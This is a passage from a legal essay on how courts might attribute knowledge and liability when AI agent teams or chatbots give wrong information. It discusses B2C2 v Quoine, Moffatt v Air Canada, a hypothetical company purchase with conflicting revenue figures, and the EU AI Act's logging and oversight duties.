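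Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because the other customers had made a mistake that B2C2 knew or should have known about. The majority of the court considered what B2C2's programmer knew, or should have known, from the time he wrote the software until the trades took place. It would have been enough if he had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would ever accept the price, and had set out to profit from it, even if he had not foreseen the exact mistake. But the trial judge had found that he chose the price to keep the program running when the exchange had too few orders. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract.

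One judge, Jonathan Mance, disagreed and would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the circumstances. B2C2 itself had reported a "Major Quoine database breakdown" the next morning.

The majority's approach is hard to apply to a team of agents. B2C2's program always gave the same output for the same input, and its programmer had chosen the price himself. An agent team can give different outputs for the same input, and its developer had no opinion about the revenue of a company whose documents the agents would read later. The trial judge had left open how to treat artificial intelligence that could be said to have "a mind of its own". But the majority also took into account what the person running the software learned before the contract was complete, so a manager who hears about the $41m and lets the agents carry on could not rely on the developer's ignorance.

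### When a chatbot gives the wrong answer

A company can also be liable for a false statement without knowing it is false. Jake Moffatt booked a flight with Air Canada after a death in the family. The airline's chatbot had said customers could apply for its reduced bereavement fare after buying a ticket, but another page of the same website said they couldn't. The airline refused the discount, and in 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered it to pay him.

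According to the law firm Lerners, the tribunal found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care and had carelessly given misleading information, and that Moffatt relied on it and lost money. These findings did not require proof of what the airline or its chatbot knew. Two law academics discussed the ruling on a mailing list under the title *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*. Low (2024) quoted the tribunal's statement that the chatbot was simply part of the airline's website, which answered the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Hedley (2024) cautioned that this was a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis, so it is weak authority for other courts.

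Air Canada's position resembled the firm's. It had the right answer stored in one place and asserted the wrong one in another.

### The company purchase in court

Suppose the firm borrows money for the purchase and, relying on the lead's advice, tells the new lender that the company's revenue is $48m. The true figure is $41m, and the lender loses money. Suppose also that a court treats what an AI agent has read like what an employee knows, although none of these cases decided whether it should. The table simplifies the rules and ignores differences between countries.

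| Basis of the lender's claim | Result with separate memories | Does adding them up change it? |
|---|---|---|
| The firm promised that the figure was right | The firm pays, because the figure was wrong | No |
| The firm was careless, as in Moffatt's case | Depends on whether reasonable care included comparing the documents | No |
| The firm knowingly made a false claim, by the D.C. Circuit's standard | The firm wins if no one knew and its set-up was not reckless | The court doesn't allow it |
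| The firm knew, by the First Circuit's standard | No single agent knew that the sources disagreed | Yes, the firm knew they disagreed, but willfulness needs separate proof |

Combining the workers' memories gives the firm only their distributed knowledge, which is that the documents disagreed. Even so, giving a lender the $48m figure without any warning looks much worse if the firm knew about the disagreement.

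Worker 2 read the $41m figure, so there is no need to add together what different agents knew. In the bank's case, the judge told the jury that the bank knew whatever any one employee learned on the job. If that rule applied to AI agents, the firm would be treated as knowing every figure that any of its agents had read, including thousands that no person had seen. That seems too strict where punishment depends on dishonesty, but it could make sense where the firm has a duty to search its own records.

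If worker 1 reads worker 2's note in shared memory, it has both figures in its context, and nobody needs to combine separate memories to show that one agent had all the information. A firm might therefore keep its agents' memories apart to avoid knowing too much. The D.C. Circuit's rule on recklessness handles this better than treating every separation as guilty knowledge, because a bank's confidentiality terms can be a good reason to restrict a loan file. A firm would have a harder time defending the design if its own tests showed that its team kept missing conflicts.

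Collective knowledge can also hurt the firm when it sues. Suppose the seller promised that revenue was $48m, but the contract bars claims over anything the buyer already knew. If what worker 2 read counts as the firm's knowledge, the firm could lose its claim because of a page that no person at the firm had opened. The parties can avoid this problem by listing in the contract the people whose knowledge counts and stating whether AI agents are included.

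Without a promise about revenue, the firm may be unable to undo the purchase. The Singapore court explained that, under common law, a mistake about a fact behind a decision doesn't cancel a contract unless the fact is one of its terms. This holds even if the other side knew about the mistake.

### Teams that cross company boundaries

The buyer, the seller and the bank might each send agents to a shared data room that a fourth company runs. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organization governs, systems that several organizations run under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. The further a system is from control by one organization, the less each company can fix by itself.

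Suppose the seller's agent writes $48m in the data room, the buyer's agent repeats it, and the bank's agent has a figure of $41m that it isn't allowed to share. Together the agents know the same things as in the company case, but no single company has both figures. The collective knowledge doctrine pools what people know while working for one corporation, so it gives no reason to attribute the bank's knowledge to the buyer. If the buyer's own agents had read both documents, the buyer would have known that the figures disagreed, but in this case nobody knew.

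The companies' incentives can also conflict, as Reid and colleagues warn. The seller gains if the $41m never comes up, and a company that corrects its own entry may be admitting liability. The data room's rules should therefore settle in advance how long each company keeps its logs, who has to tell readers about a correction, and who pays if nobody tells them.

Each company could reasonably answer for what its own agents assert and for what it chooses to rely on, while the fourth company answers for the accuracy of the record. On the open internet, the firm may not know who runs the other agents, so it can rely on little besides its own checks.

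### Statutory duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, turns some of these duties into law for uses it classes as high-risk. Providers must design such systems to record events automatically and to let people understand their limits, override them and stop them. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and monitor the system. They must also keep the logs they control for at least six months, whereas Claude Code keeps transcripts for 30 days by default.

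The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and checking individuals' credit, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as elevators.

Advice on buying a company is not on the list, so these duties would probably not apply to the firm's team. They could apply if the firm later used the same agents to decide which of the company's employees to dismiss. Even then, the Act would help people inspect and correct the agents' work, but it has no general rule on who compensates the victims of a mistake.
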